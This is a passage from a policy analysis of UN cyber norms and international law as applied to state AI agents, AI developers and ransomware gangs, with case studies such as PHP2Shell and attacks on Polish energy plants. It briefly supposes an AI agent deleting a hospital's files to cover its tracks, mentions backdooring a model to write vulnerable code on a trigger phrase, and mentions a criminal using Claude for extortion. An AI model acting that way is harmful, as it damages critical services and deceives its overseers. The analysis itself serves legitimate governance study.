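The first is sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and what is on it, including computers. In *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Kułaga (2024) distinguishes three models of sovereignty in states' positions, one of which treats it as "only a principle". Britain is the best-known supporter of that view, which holds that sovereignty underlies other rules but is not itself a rule that a state can break, so an intrusion is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule. Brazil and Canada hold that sovereignty is itself a rule, according to statements collected by the CCDCOE,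 a NATO-accredited cyber defence research centre.

States that accept the rule disagree about what breaks it. At the Global Mechanism's first substantive plenary, Costa Rica mentioned physical damage, loss of functionality and interference with inherently governmental functions, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026). Brazil goes further and regards even the interception of telecommunications as a violation. Visek (2025), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, recounts the view of Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the US State Department, that states would settle the question through what they do and whether they accept it as a legal obligation. Nearly ten years after Egan set out that view, states still have not settled the question.

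The second rule, non-intervention, forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy. New Zealand told the plenary that states agree on this but have not settled when a cyber operation becomes coercive. Since coercion normally means pressuring someone for a purpose, the rule is hard to apply to the theft of secrets or an accidental outage.

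The third is the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. Marques reports that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States are among the governments that judge whether a cyber operation counts as force mainly by its consequences. It may count if, much like a conventional attack, it kills or injures people, destroys property or severely disrupts critical infrastructure. Cuba's delegate, by contrast, told the plenary that a cyber action is not an armed attack because it lacks the physical characteristics of one, and warned that treating the two alike would let states answer a hack with military force in the name of self-defence. States did agree in the 2025 report that an operation short of force may still violate sovereignty or the ban on intervention, "depending on the circumstances".

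The law of armed conflict is the most contested of the four. It applies only once an armed conflict exists, and requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) lists Cuba, Russia and Nicaragua among the states that were cautious about applying it in cyberspace. At the 2026 plenary, China called for "greater prudence", arguing that combatants and civilians are already hard to tell apart in cyber conflict and that technology companies' involvement makes this harder. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, insisted that applying this law does not make conflict more likely.

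The groups that were supposed to resolve the 2017 disagreement have thus ended without doing so. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia, Cuba and China wanted strong language on the exclusively peaceful use of ICTs in the final negotiations of July 2025, while other countries wanted to soften that language and affirm the rules of war. The final report only repeats the cautious 2021 wording on armed conflict.

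Governments also disagree about whether the existing law is enough. South Korea told the plenary that it is. Iran pointed to the UN Cybercrime Convention and argued that states would not have negotiated a new treaty if the old rules had covered everything. Some states, including Brazil, see no contradiction between clarifying the present law and adding to it later. Kiribati asked for patience because it sent three people to the session and the official who would draft its legal position also "must do everything else".

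Kiribati's problem is common. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, puts the number of states with published positions at 37, fewer than one in five UN members. The European Union told the plenary that more than 100 states had published positions "either individually or collectively". Both figures can be right, because the EU's relies heavily on the joint documents of the African Union and the EU itself. A joint document shows broad agreement, but it may leave open the details that would decide a particular case, and the African Group noted that each member remains free to articulate its own position. For most countries, then, outsiders cannot say with much confidence whether the government would regard a given AI-enabled attack as illegal.

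### Who is responsible for what an AI agent does

The rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, make a state answerable for the conduct of its organs, such as its armed forces and intelligence services. These rules were written for people, and it is not obvious how to apply them when a state's AI agent does something unlawful that no official wanted, hours or days after the last human decision.

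In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin looks for the human decisions behind what an AI system does, because a state can act only through human beings. An operator who has no real influence over a system has arguably not caused what it does, so the relevant conduct may be an earlier decision. If a system runs by itself once switched on, the conduct that matters is the decision to deploy it and set its limits. If an operator formally approves the system's suggestions but cannot really assess them, the decision to adopt such a system may matter more than the approval. Some other lawyers see no difficulty, because whatever a state's forces do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, with or without AI.

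Boutin concludes that states face no "responsibility gap" for military AI, and says that many of the arguments apply to other government uses of AI. A state could also be responsible before anyone is hurt, for instance if it kept developing a system after finding that the system could not comply with the law of war. Treating a very advanced AI as an agent of the state in its own right would make the state responsible even without a human decision, but Boutin finds this problematic because it implies that machines can have legal or moral standing.

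Marques reaches a similar conclusion by stressing that a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A government therefore could not escape responsibility by showing that an intelligence unit had deployed an agent without permission. Blaming an outsider who had manipulated the agent would probably fail too, unless the manipulation was so novel that nobody could reasonably have anticipated it.

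These arguments establish only who is responsible for conduct that breaks a rule. They do not make lawful spying unlawful or turn an accident into an intentional attack.

### Four cases

The table gives a verdict on four operations under norm (f), each carried out by a state's own agency in peacetime.

| What the AI agents do | Does norm (f) cover it? | Main disputed point |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down a foreign power grid | Yes | Which legal rule the attack breaks |
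| Pre-position in the grid without disrupting it | Probably not | Whether hidden access is already an impairment |
| Spy on a foreign ministry | No | Whether spying violates sovereignty |
| Disable a hospital by mistake while spying | Probably not | Whether impairment has to be intentional |

**The grid attack.** The agency ordered the blackout, so its conduct and intention are clear, and electricity is a public service by any definition. Almost every government could also find a reason to call the attack unlawful. Those that treat sovereignty as a rule need only point to the loss of function. Britain and others that do not would have to show coercion or force. A blackout meant to extract a concession is coercive, and states that judge force by its consequences would count a long blackout that endangered lives. Britain and the others would find it harder to classify a short blackout with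 no demand attached, perhaps one meant to test a weapon. The attacker's best defence would be that it was taking a lawful countermeasure, to which the norm would not apply, but a countermeasure has to be proportionate and may not involve force.

In **pre-positioning**, the agents hide in the grid's control systems so that the state can disrupt those systems later. A victim could argue that a control system it can no longer trust is already impaired, and that it may have to take equipment out of service to clean it. This reading is strained, because norm (f) concerns the use of infrastructure "to provide services to the public", and the public still has power. The intrusion may well violate sovereignty, at least in Brazil's view, but norm (f) covers an unlawful act only if it also causes damage or impairment. Secret access is also hard to call a threat of force, since the victim doesn't know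 about it.

Two other norms come slightly closer to forbidding a state from breaking into a power grid and keeping its access for later use, but neither clearly does. The United Nations guidance on norm (a) encourages states to refrain from activities that can threaten international peace, and norm (i) addresses harmful hidden functions in products.

AI makes this gap more serious. Human hackers with access to a grid normally need a further order before they disrupt it, but an AI agent may have standing permission to act in certain circumstances, so the decision to plant it may be the last one a person makes. Norm (f) gives the victim very little basis for complaint until the agent acts. If it then causes a blackout, the state has conducted an attack of the first kind and could hardly claim that it was only preparing.

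A government may designate its foreign ministry as critical infrastructure, but norm (f) would not cover an AI agent that copies the ministry's email, because the copying does not impair the ministry's services. That would hold even if the spying were unlawful, as some would be under Brazil's position on intercepted communications. International law has no general ban on espionage, and most states that spy want to keep it that way. Norm (e) might apply if the agents collected the private messages of large numbers of people, because the guidance criticises unlawful mass surveillance. Agents can read far more mail than human analysts can, so a spy agency may reach that scale sooner than it used to. The norms would still not cover a targeted theft of diplomatic secrets.

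An AI agent on its way to an espionage target might pass through a hospital's network and, to cover its tracks, delete files that the hospital needs to admit patients. The guidance lists healthcare as an example of critical infrastructure, and the hospital would no longer be able to provide its services, though nobody intended that. If "intentionally" in norm (f) applies to impairment as well as damage, the norm does not cover this case. If it applies only to damage, the norm covers the case as long as the operation was also unlawful.

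The binding law may cover more than the voluntary norm. In the view of a state like Costa Rica, the hospital's loss of function could violate sovereignty, and a mistake does not necessarily excuse a violation. By Boutin's reasoning, the state is responsible because its spy agency decided to deploy the agent. By Marques's, it matters whether the agency could have foreseen the damage, and it probably could have if it let an agent delete files in networks the agency had never examined. The state might then owe the hospital's country reparation for an act that did not breach norm (f). That claim would be much harder to make under Britain's view of sovereignty, since an accident coerces nobody, though the rules on force could apply if patients died.

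A state that deliberately attacked a hospital could also claim that its AI agent had made a mistake, and the victim would have trouble proving otherwise. The excuse would be weaker if the state learned of the damage and left the agent running. A promising addition to the existing norms would be a promise by states to prevent foreseeable harm by their AI agents, because they could make it without agreeing on what anyone intended.

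## How far the norms reach AI developers, criminals and openly released models

The eleven norms are promises governments have made about their own conduct. Companies that train models, gangs that rent them and researchers who post them for download have made no such promises, yet most proposed red lines on AI are aimed at people like these. The norms can affect them only indirectly, where a government has agreed to act on what happens on its territory. Most of those commitments are in norms (c), (i) and (j). For an AI developer, norm (i) matters before a release, (j) when a model finds a flaw in somebody's software, and (c) once an attack is under way.

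### Norm (c): attacks that pass through a state's territory

Norm (c), under which states should not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful acts, expresses the legal principle of due diligence. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for mines that damaged two British warships in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, traces norm (c) to due diligence but notes that states interpret the norm differently.

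Under the United Nations guidance, a state is expected to act only once it learns of a wrongful act or another state notifies it in good faith. It should then take appropriate steps that are "reasonably available and feasible" to find, investigate and address the activity. It doesn't have to monitor everything on its networks, and it can ask for help if it lacks the capacity to act.

Suppose attackers are running an intrusion through a model on a company's servers. The activity is passing through the country where the servers are, so under norm (c) that country's government, once told, should get the company to cut off the attackers. The government may need a law that lets it order this, because otherwise it depends on the company's goodwill. The norm gives it no reason to inspect the model beforehand. Knowing in general that some customers misuse a model probably doesn't trigger the norm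 either, since the guidance is about ending "ongoing activity".

The term "internationally wrongful acts" is also a problem because, strictly speaking, only states can commit them. A ransomware gang working for itself commits an ordinary crime. The guidance nevertheless refers to non-state actors committing such acts, so the experts evidently meant something wider, perhaps any act that would be wrongful if a state did it. According to Kastelic, France and Switzerland are among the states that see the norm as useful against ransomware. But a government that preferred to leave its local gangs alone could insist on the literal reading.

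States also disagree about whether due diligence is a legal obligation. Kastelic lists the Netherlands, Iran and the European Union, speaking for 35 states, among those that say it is, and Israel and Portugal among those that regard it as a voluntary expectation. Portugal is an EU member, so EU members disagree too. Even if due diligence were an obligation, it would be one of conduct, meaning that a state would breach it by not trying rather than by trying and failing. Kastelic records no similar dispute over norms (i) and (j), which states discuss as voluntary.

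### Norm (i): is a general-purpose model a malicious tool?

Norm (i) covers keeping the ICT supply chain secure and preventing both the spread of "malicious ICT tools and techniques" and the use of harmful hidden functions.

The United Nations guidance on norm (i), which covers the supply chain, suggests that governments set up independent certification and require vendors to build in safety and security throughout a product's life. A government could apply this to an AI developer by requiring it to test models for dangerous cyber skills before release, protect them against theft and check who gets a version with fewer safeguards. But the guidance lists its measures as things states "can consider", so a government that took none of them would only be ignoring advice. The norm's stated aim is that "end users can have confidence" in what they buy, so it would have to be read fairly broadly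 to cover a model that is safe for its user but dangerous to everyone else.

The half about malicious tools fits better, but only if a general-purpose model counts as a malicious tool, a term the UN texts don't define. A test based on capability would cover the strongest models with their safeguards off, but also much of what security firms use. A test based on actual use would cover almost any software. A test based on purpose is easier to defend. Under it, a model built to write code and answer questions would not count as malicious, but a version retrained on malware and sold on a criminal forum would.

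States seem to lean towards judging tools by their purpose or use. In their 2025 United Nations report, they called technologies neutral and said that even commercial hacking tools "could be used in a manner consistent with international law". If states won't call a tool built for intrusion malicious in itself, they are unlikely to describe a chatbot that way. They also wanted to ensure that measures against intrusion tools would not stop developing countries from obtaining ICT tools for lawful purposes, and they would probably raise the same concern about a limit on releasing models.

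Norm (i) can still apply to what people build around a model. Software that connects a model to stolen passwords and scanning programs is clearly meant for attacks, whoever made the model. A published method for bypassing a model's safeguards might count as a malicious "technique". Secretly training a model to write vulnerable code whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase would clearly create a harmful hidden function.

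### What the UN Cybercrime Convention adds

The UN Cybercrime Convention reaches criminals more directly. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Once forty states have ratified it, it requires those that ratify to make certain acts crimes in their own law, including breaking into a computer system and interfering with its data or operation. Each act is the same offence whether or not a gang uses AI to commit it.

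The convention also contains a purpose test for tools. States must criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for such offences, if the person intends it to be used that way, with an exception for authorised testing. Someone who sells a model retrained for extortion would probably commit this offence. A laboratory that releases a powerful general-purpose model with careless safeguards would not, because the model has other main purposes and the laboratory doesn't intend the crimes. The treaty therefore supports the narrow reading of "malicious tool" and leaves negligent release to national law.

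The convention is useful mostly for obtaining evidence. Norm (d), on cooperation against criminals, commits states to very little, whereas the convention has procedures for preserving electronic data quickly, contact points that operate around the clock, and rules on legal assistance and extradition. A prosecutor in the victim's country could use these to ask the developer's country to secure a gang's exchanges with a model before the company deletes them. Human rights groups and technology companies have objected that the powers to collect evidence are too broad and that the text protects security researchers poorly. The second objection matters for AI because researchers who use models to look for flaws often work close to the limits of the law.

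### The Pall Mall Process

The nearest precedent for limiting who may obtain dangerous cyber capabilities is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in London in February 2024 to address commercial hacking tools such as spyware. About two dozen states, including the United States, and companies such as Google and Microsoft joined a declaration against the spread and irresponsible use of these tools. Russia and China did not join, nor did Israel, where several of the best-known spyware firms are based.

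A code of practice for governments followed in Paris in April 2025. About twenty states endorsed it at first, and the United States was not among them. The code is voluntary, like the UN norms, but it is much more specific about the market, covering export controls, oversight of a government's own use of the tools, and how governments choose their suppliers.

The Pall Mall Process has had some influence at the UN. Kastelic reports that Britain, Canada, France and Switzerland were among the states that proposed extra guidance for norm (i) on commercial hacking tools, drawing on initiatives such as Pall Mall. The 2025 United Nations report then recorded, under norm (i), a proposal that states ensure the "development, facilitation, dissemination, purchase, transfer, export or use" of such tools is consistent with international law. The language is weak, but a group of willing states got its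 subject into a text that all 193 members accepted, without needing a new norm.

An AI version would be harder to enforce. Governments are the main customers for spyware, so they can punish a careless vendor by buying from another. Losing government business would barely affect an AI company with hundreds of millions of users, and it would not affect a group that gives its model away.

### Norm (j): the PHP flaws of October 2026

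Norm (j) calls for the responsible reporting of software flaws. To carry it out, a government could encourage an AI developer to tell the software's maintainers privately when its model finds a flaw, and perhaps protect outside researchers who use the model to find and report flaws. The United Nations guidance also suggests curbing the commercial trade in flaws.

The programming language PHP runs some 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could exploit them and nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team called Calif used AI to develop working exploits and reported them to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities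 Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10.

By its own account, the Foundation knew about one of the flaws in 2024 but could not agree on a fix (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). It has asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security.

Those who knew about the flaws had agreed to keep the details secret until a set date, so that fixes would be ready for everyone at once. The details leaked, and PHP issued emergency fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, with mass activity shortly after the fixes came out. Chainguard, a software security company, had shipped fixes before the embargo ended, and its chief executive cited reports of attacks as justification. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) rejects those reports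 as unsound and calls the decision wrong. Whether attackers already knew about the flaws matters because a fix reveals a flaw to anyone who compares the old and new code. Shipping early protected customers if attackers already knew, but may otherwise have exposed the flaws to them.

The damage seems to have been limited. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution, according to *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026). China-linked hackers compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026). Whittaker judges that a wave of mass hacks was largely averted. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. That is hard to answer because a successful emergency response and an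 unnecessary one look much alike afterwards.

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI presented the episode as a success for defenders because advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That is fair but incomplete. Researchers and companies did most of what norm (j) recommends, and they did it privately. The two-year delay was a different kind of failure, because somebody had found the problem but the people responsible did not fix it. Encouraging more reports would not have helped them, though money for maintainers might have.

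AI also weakens the assumption behind an embargo, which is that few others will find the same flaw before the embargo ends. Calif found PHP2Shell through AI-assisted testing, and Dowling credits the security firm Wiz with doing the same. If several teams can find a flaw with commercial models, attackers can too, and a flaw that would once have stayed secret for months may now stay secret for weeks. The UN guidance doesn't suggest how long an embargo should last or who may end it early.

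Norm (j) also does not say who should be told about a flaw first. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a government ministry within two days. Chinese officials can present this as responsible reporting, while foreign critics suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies can use the flaws before anyone fixes them. Norm (j) does not clearly forbid that, and it does not require governments to disclose the flaws they find themselves.

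### Three cases

Suppose a ransomware gang in one country attacks a hospital in another, using a model from a developer in a third. In the last row of the table, the developer has released its model but no attack has happened yet.

| Case | What the developer's state should do | What the gang's state should do |
|---|---|---|
| The gang uses a hosted model | Have the company cut off access and keep its records | Stop the attack, investigate and prosecute |
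| The gang runs an open-weight model | Nothing clear once the model is out | The same, with less evidence from the developer |
| A developer releases a model with strong offensive skill and weak safeguards | Consider requiring safeguards beforehand | Nothing yet |

**The hosted model** is the easiest case. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) points out that a company hosting an AI agent may be able to monitor, restrict or halt it, which governments usually cannot do. Anthropic has intervened in this way against extortion, though not classic ransomware. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and threaten to publish it. Anthropic banned the accounts.

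The developer's government could deny that norm (c) applied, arguing that a gang cannot commit an internationally wrongful act. Norm (h) avoids that problem when the target is a hospital. Under it, states should respond to appropriate requests to mitigate "malicious ICT activity" from their territory against another state's critical infrastructure, and nobody has to show that a state was behind the activity.

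The main difficulty is that a model can finish an intrusion in hours, while a request between foreign ministries may take longer than that to reach the right official. Baldoni proposes that governments decide in advance when a provider may revoke access or suspend an agent, so that the provider need not wait for an order. Even then, the gang may return under another name through one of the illegal resellers that Britain's cyber agency has described.

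The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off the gang's access. It may not even know about the attack, and it has no record of what the gang typed. If the gang rents computers from a cloud company, norm (c) concerns the country where those computers are, provided someone can tell that a rented machine is attacking a hospital. If the gang runs the model on its own machines at home, stopping the attack depends on its own government. Victims of gangs in uncooperative countries are therefore worse off than they would be with a hosted model, where a friendly government could at least have gone to the developer.

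The norms have least to offer against careless releases. When a model is released, there is no attack yet for norm (c) to apply to, and norm (i) contains only suggestions about safeguards. If attacks followed within weeks, the victims' governments could say that the developer's government now knew what the model was being used for and was still letting people download it. That government could, and perhaps should, order the download page closed, but thousands of copies would already be elsewhere. This changes only if the government meant to arm the attackers. A state that arranged a model's release so that a particular gang could use it against foreign hospitals would be knowingly supporting the attacks, and norm (f) could apply.

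### Companies that hack for governments

When a company carries out an operation on a government's instructions, norms (f) and (k) apply directly to the state, because the law of state responsibility treats conduct that a state directs or controls as the state's own. States also agreed in 2021 that they must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts with ICTs.

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum, allows vetted American companies to spy on foreign cybercriminal groups and disrupt their systems. *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain* (2026), a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, dates the memorandum to 12 August and links it to a promise in that year's cyber strategy to "unleash the private sector".

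The controls are fairly strict. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must both review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force. The government can require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that finds it has gone beyond its approved limits must stop and report this at once. The approval rule is a helpful precedent for proposals that states require human authorisation for serious AI-enabled operations, because a major cyber power already requires something similar of its contractors. The memorandum doesn't mention AI agents, although it encourages officials to automate parts of the programme.

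Other governments may see it differently. Disrupting a foreign payment system might injure nobody and fall short of force, so the two officials could approve an operation that did this if they thought it complied with America's international obligations. Under the memorandum, officials must also assume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, and they will sometimes be wrong. Under the UN guidance on norm (c), a victim should notify the state an attack is coming from, but the memorandum's public text requires coordination only among American agencies. The state hosting the criminals' servers may therefore first hear of the problem when an American company disables them.

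Bearman (2026) argues in *AI-Cyber Operations* that the United States can lead in AI-enabled operations only if government and industry create appropriate safeguards. Other countries that set up similar programmes will presumably also want to write their own safeguards.

### Whether national law is enough

One view is that the existing norms are sufficient if governments turn them into national law. A government could require developers to test their models, vet customers who get fewer safeguards, report serious misuse and cut off attackers on request, and describe this as carrying out norms (c), (i) and (j). It would not have to wait for 193 states to agree on what counts as a dangerous model. Few countries host the leading developers, so a handful of laws would cover most of the market. According to Kastelic, Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States already make a similar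 argument about cyber norms in general, that the problem is poor compliance and not a shortage of rules.

The opposing view is that a release limit needs its own instrument, because one permissive country can undo the work of the others. If a developer there publishes a dangerous model, criminals everywhere can obtain it the same day. The norms set no threshold for danger and do not require states to report what they have done about their developers. Proposals to go further have not reached consensus. Iran proposed in the last working group that governments hold companies with effects abroad accountable, Bangladesh proposed something similar for all non-state actors, and China called for a commitment against the proliferation of offensive cyber technology. Some governments probably feared that rules on "platforms" would become rules on speech.

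The first view is mostly right about hosted models, where the developer keeps control and a government can order it to act. It is much less convincing for open-weight models, because any useful step has to be taken before release, the stage where the norms are weakest. The countries with capable developers would have to agree on what to test for and when to hold a model back. A small group that includes the companies is better suited to this, in a process more like Pall Mall than the negotiation of a twelfth norm. The group would need to include China, which did not join Pall Mall.

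## Whether the norms have restrained states

A government will probably accept a limit on its own AI operations only if it expects other governments to keep to it as well. The eleven norms have been in place since 2015, which gives more than a decade of evidence about how states treat such voluntary promises. Counting attacks on critical infrastructure shows very little about whether the norms have restrained states, so it helps to decide first what a working norm would look like.

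### What would count as success

The clearest sign that the norms have restrained states would be a government that could shut down a rival's power grid, and had some reason to, but held back because it had promised to. Outsiders rarely learn of such decisions, because an attack that nobody launches leaves no trace.

What governments say about attacks is easier to observe. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on US support for rebels in Nicaragua, reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it seems to break it but claims an exception. Similar reasoning should apply to a voluntary norm. If a government accused of attacking a power station argues that the station was supplying an enemy's army, it has accepted that it owes an explanation. A flat denial is harder to interpret. The government may not want to be seen breaking its word, but it may equally fear retaliation, and sometimes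 it will be innocent.

A norm can also affect governments that don't believe in it, if they would lose trade, allies or influence by breaking it. But the norm has to be at least part of the reason for the loss. If a victim's allies would have imposed the same sanctions without any UN text, the text made no difference.

### Why incident counts cannot settle it

Hostile states such as Russia, China and Iran were probably behind about 75 percent of the incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, according to Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services*. This figure doesn't measure how often states violated norm (f), which tells them not to damage such infrastructure, because an "incident" could be anything from a stolen password to a blackout, and the norm doesn't cover most spying.

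Trends over time are also hard to interpret. More governments have cyber forces than in 2015, more equipment is online, and security companies look harder for intrusions and publish more of what they find. The number of reported intrusions would therefore rise even if every government had become more restrained. The most recent year's count will always be too low, because intrusions take time to discover. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Hollis and Finnemore 2016) cites a security company's estimate that intruders spent an average of 205 days inside a victim's system before anyone noticed.

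Public datasets have the same weaknesses. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a research consortium, rely largely on what governments, journalists and security companies disclose. Western companies publish far more about Russian and Chinese operations than about American or Israeli ones.

A fall in the number of attacks can also mislead. *Governance of cyberspace and the malicious use of information and communications technology*, Pytlak's chapter on 2023 for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites Microsoft's finding that nearly half of the destructive Russian attacks it had seen on Ukrainian networks came in the first six weeks of the full-scale invasion. The UN norms are not a plausible cause of the decline that followed. Russia may have used up the access it had prepared, or found missiles more effective.

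No one can observe how states would have behaved since 2015 without the norms, so the nearest substitute is the period before them. In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20 of them, most of it minor. They could count only conflict that had become public, so the true figure is certainly higher. Still, the finding weakens the case for crediting the norms with the restraint seen since 2015, because states were apparently already showing a good deal of it.

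### The main cases

The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The attackers had broken in months earlier, so the date is a coincidence.

| Date | Target and effect | Accused state | How accusers described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Ukrainian power distributors; blackouts of up to six hours | Russia | A crime, in a US indictment of 2020 |
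| December 2016 | Substation near Kyiv; about a fifth of the city's power lost for an hour | Russia | A crime, in the same indictment |
| May 2017 | WannaCry ransomware; computers in some 150 countries, including at least 80 English health trusts | North Korea | Reckless |
| June 2017 | NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine; about $10 billion in damage worldwide | Russia | Reckless and indiscriminate |
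| February 2022 | Viasat satellite modems; lost connections in Ukraine and several EU countries | Russia | Contrary to what all UN members expect |
| Exposed in 2023 | Volt Typhoon; hidden access to US power, water and transport systems, without disruption | China | Preparation for sabotage in a crisis |
| December 2025 | Polish wind and solar farms and two heat and power plants; one short outage | Russia | Contrary to law and norms, or simply reckless |
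| Reported August 2026 | A British power plant; four days offline | Iran, suspected | Mainly press reports of a suspected link |

Of these cases, the Ukrainian blackouts fit norm (f) best, provided they broke international law. WannaCry disrupted hospitals, but the attackers probably did not choose them as targets, so it may not meet the norm's requirement of intent. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western agencies link to the Chinese state, was pre-positioning, which the norm probably does not cover. The Viasat attack is also difficult to classify because it came about an hour before Russia's invasion and Ukraine's army used the network. Russia could have called the network a military target, but it denied involvement.

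The Polish case is the most informative of the recent ones because Poland was not at war and the attackers aimed to destroy equipment and data. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, describes attacks on 29 December 2025 on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. At the farms, the attackers damaged controllers and deleted system files. The grid operator could no longer communicate with the sites, although they kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to wipe the computers' data. The team compared the attacks to arson and noted that they came during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures.

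CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, described an attack on a second plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. There the attackers did shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. They had got in through a private mobile data network, where a configuration error let any connected device communicate with any other. The operators reacted quickly and nobody lost heating.

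The EU and Britain publicly blamed Centre 16 of Russia's FSB security service in July 2026, but described the offence differently. In *Cyber / Russia*, a statement from its diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU called on Russia to follow the UN framework and its norms, but did not mention norm (f). The Polish government went further in its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026), referring to actions that violated both international law and "established norms of responsible state behaviour". British ministers called the attack reckless and irresponsible in the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, but did not mention the UN norms. They also said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, whereas CERT Polska's similar figure is for heating customers.

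A week later the EU came closer to norm (f) at the Global Mechanism. In EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), the EU called states' use of criminals and private companies as proxies contrary to UN norms advising states not to let their territory be used for malicious cyber activities and "not to target the critical infrastructure of others". That paraphrase is much broader than the norm because it drops the norm's conditions. If other governments repeat it often enough without objection, it may become what people understand the norm to mean.

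Other cases from 2026 suggest that pre-positioning and disruption are both continuing. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a years-long campaign in which hackers used compromised internet-connected devices against power companies and the US Department of Energy. Suspected Iranian hackers forced a British power plant to shut down, according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026). *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the incident raised concern that attackers could repeat it elsewhere in Britain's dispersed energy system. Iran-linked hackers began by targeting exposed industrial controls from one manufacturer and by December were targeting those from several, according to *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign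 Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (The Hacker News, 2026).

A list of cases that Western governments have publicised will naturally feature their adversaries. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid. In December 2023 a group that many analysts link to Israel disabled most of Iran's petrol stations. When US forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, President Trump said that a "certain expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas, which many took to mean a cyber operation. Pytlak records Russia's accusation that NATO countries had launched more than 5,000 cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure from Ukrainian territory since 2022.

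### How the cases measure up

The norms have clearly not stopped states from attacking power grids. Russia did so in 2015 and 2016 and, if the EU and Britain are right, tried something similar in Poland in December 2025. CERT Polska regards the Polish attacks as a significant escalation and as the first destructive activity publicly attributed to the hacking group behind them.

States do appear to have become more careful in one important respect, the use of destructive worms. NotPetya spread by itself from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft, and nobody has publicly linked a state to another destructive worm on that scale since 2017. When Russia attacked Ukrainian networks with data-wiping software in 2022, it took care to confine the damage to particular networks inside Ukraine, as Microsoft noted at the time. Governments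 may have been influenced by the condemnation of NotPetya, or they may have noticed that such a weapon can also hit the country that released it.

Governments' statements are slightly more encouraging. Almost no government openly claims a right to cut off civilians' electricity in peacetime. Russia condemns attacks on infrastructure when it is the target, so it evidently expects other countries to see them as wrong. The group that attacked Iran's petrol stations said it had warned the emergency services beforehand and deliberately spared some stations, which suggests it felt a need to justify the attack. Trump's remark about Caracas is harder to reconcile with this pattern, because he seemed proud of the blackout.

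Chinese officials have publicly called Volt Typhoon an American invention. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a closed meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. If the report is accurate, the officials were making a threat rather than claiming an exception to a norm.

States that broke the norms have faced modest consequences. Pytlak writes of a "growing accountability deficit" and blames inconsistent implementation and a lack of consequences. Russia's security services have faced repeated public blame and sanctions since 2018, but the Polish attack still followed. Russia might have done more without the blame and sanctions.

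### How voluntary norms are meant to work

Political scientists are more optimistic than the many lawyers who see little point in a promise without a penalty, because people and governments obey many rules that nobody enforces. Hollis and Finnemore use a standard definition of a norm as a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave. They divide it into four parts: identity (who belongs to the group), behaviour (what members should do), propriety (why it is right) and collective expectations (members do expect it of each other).

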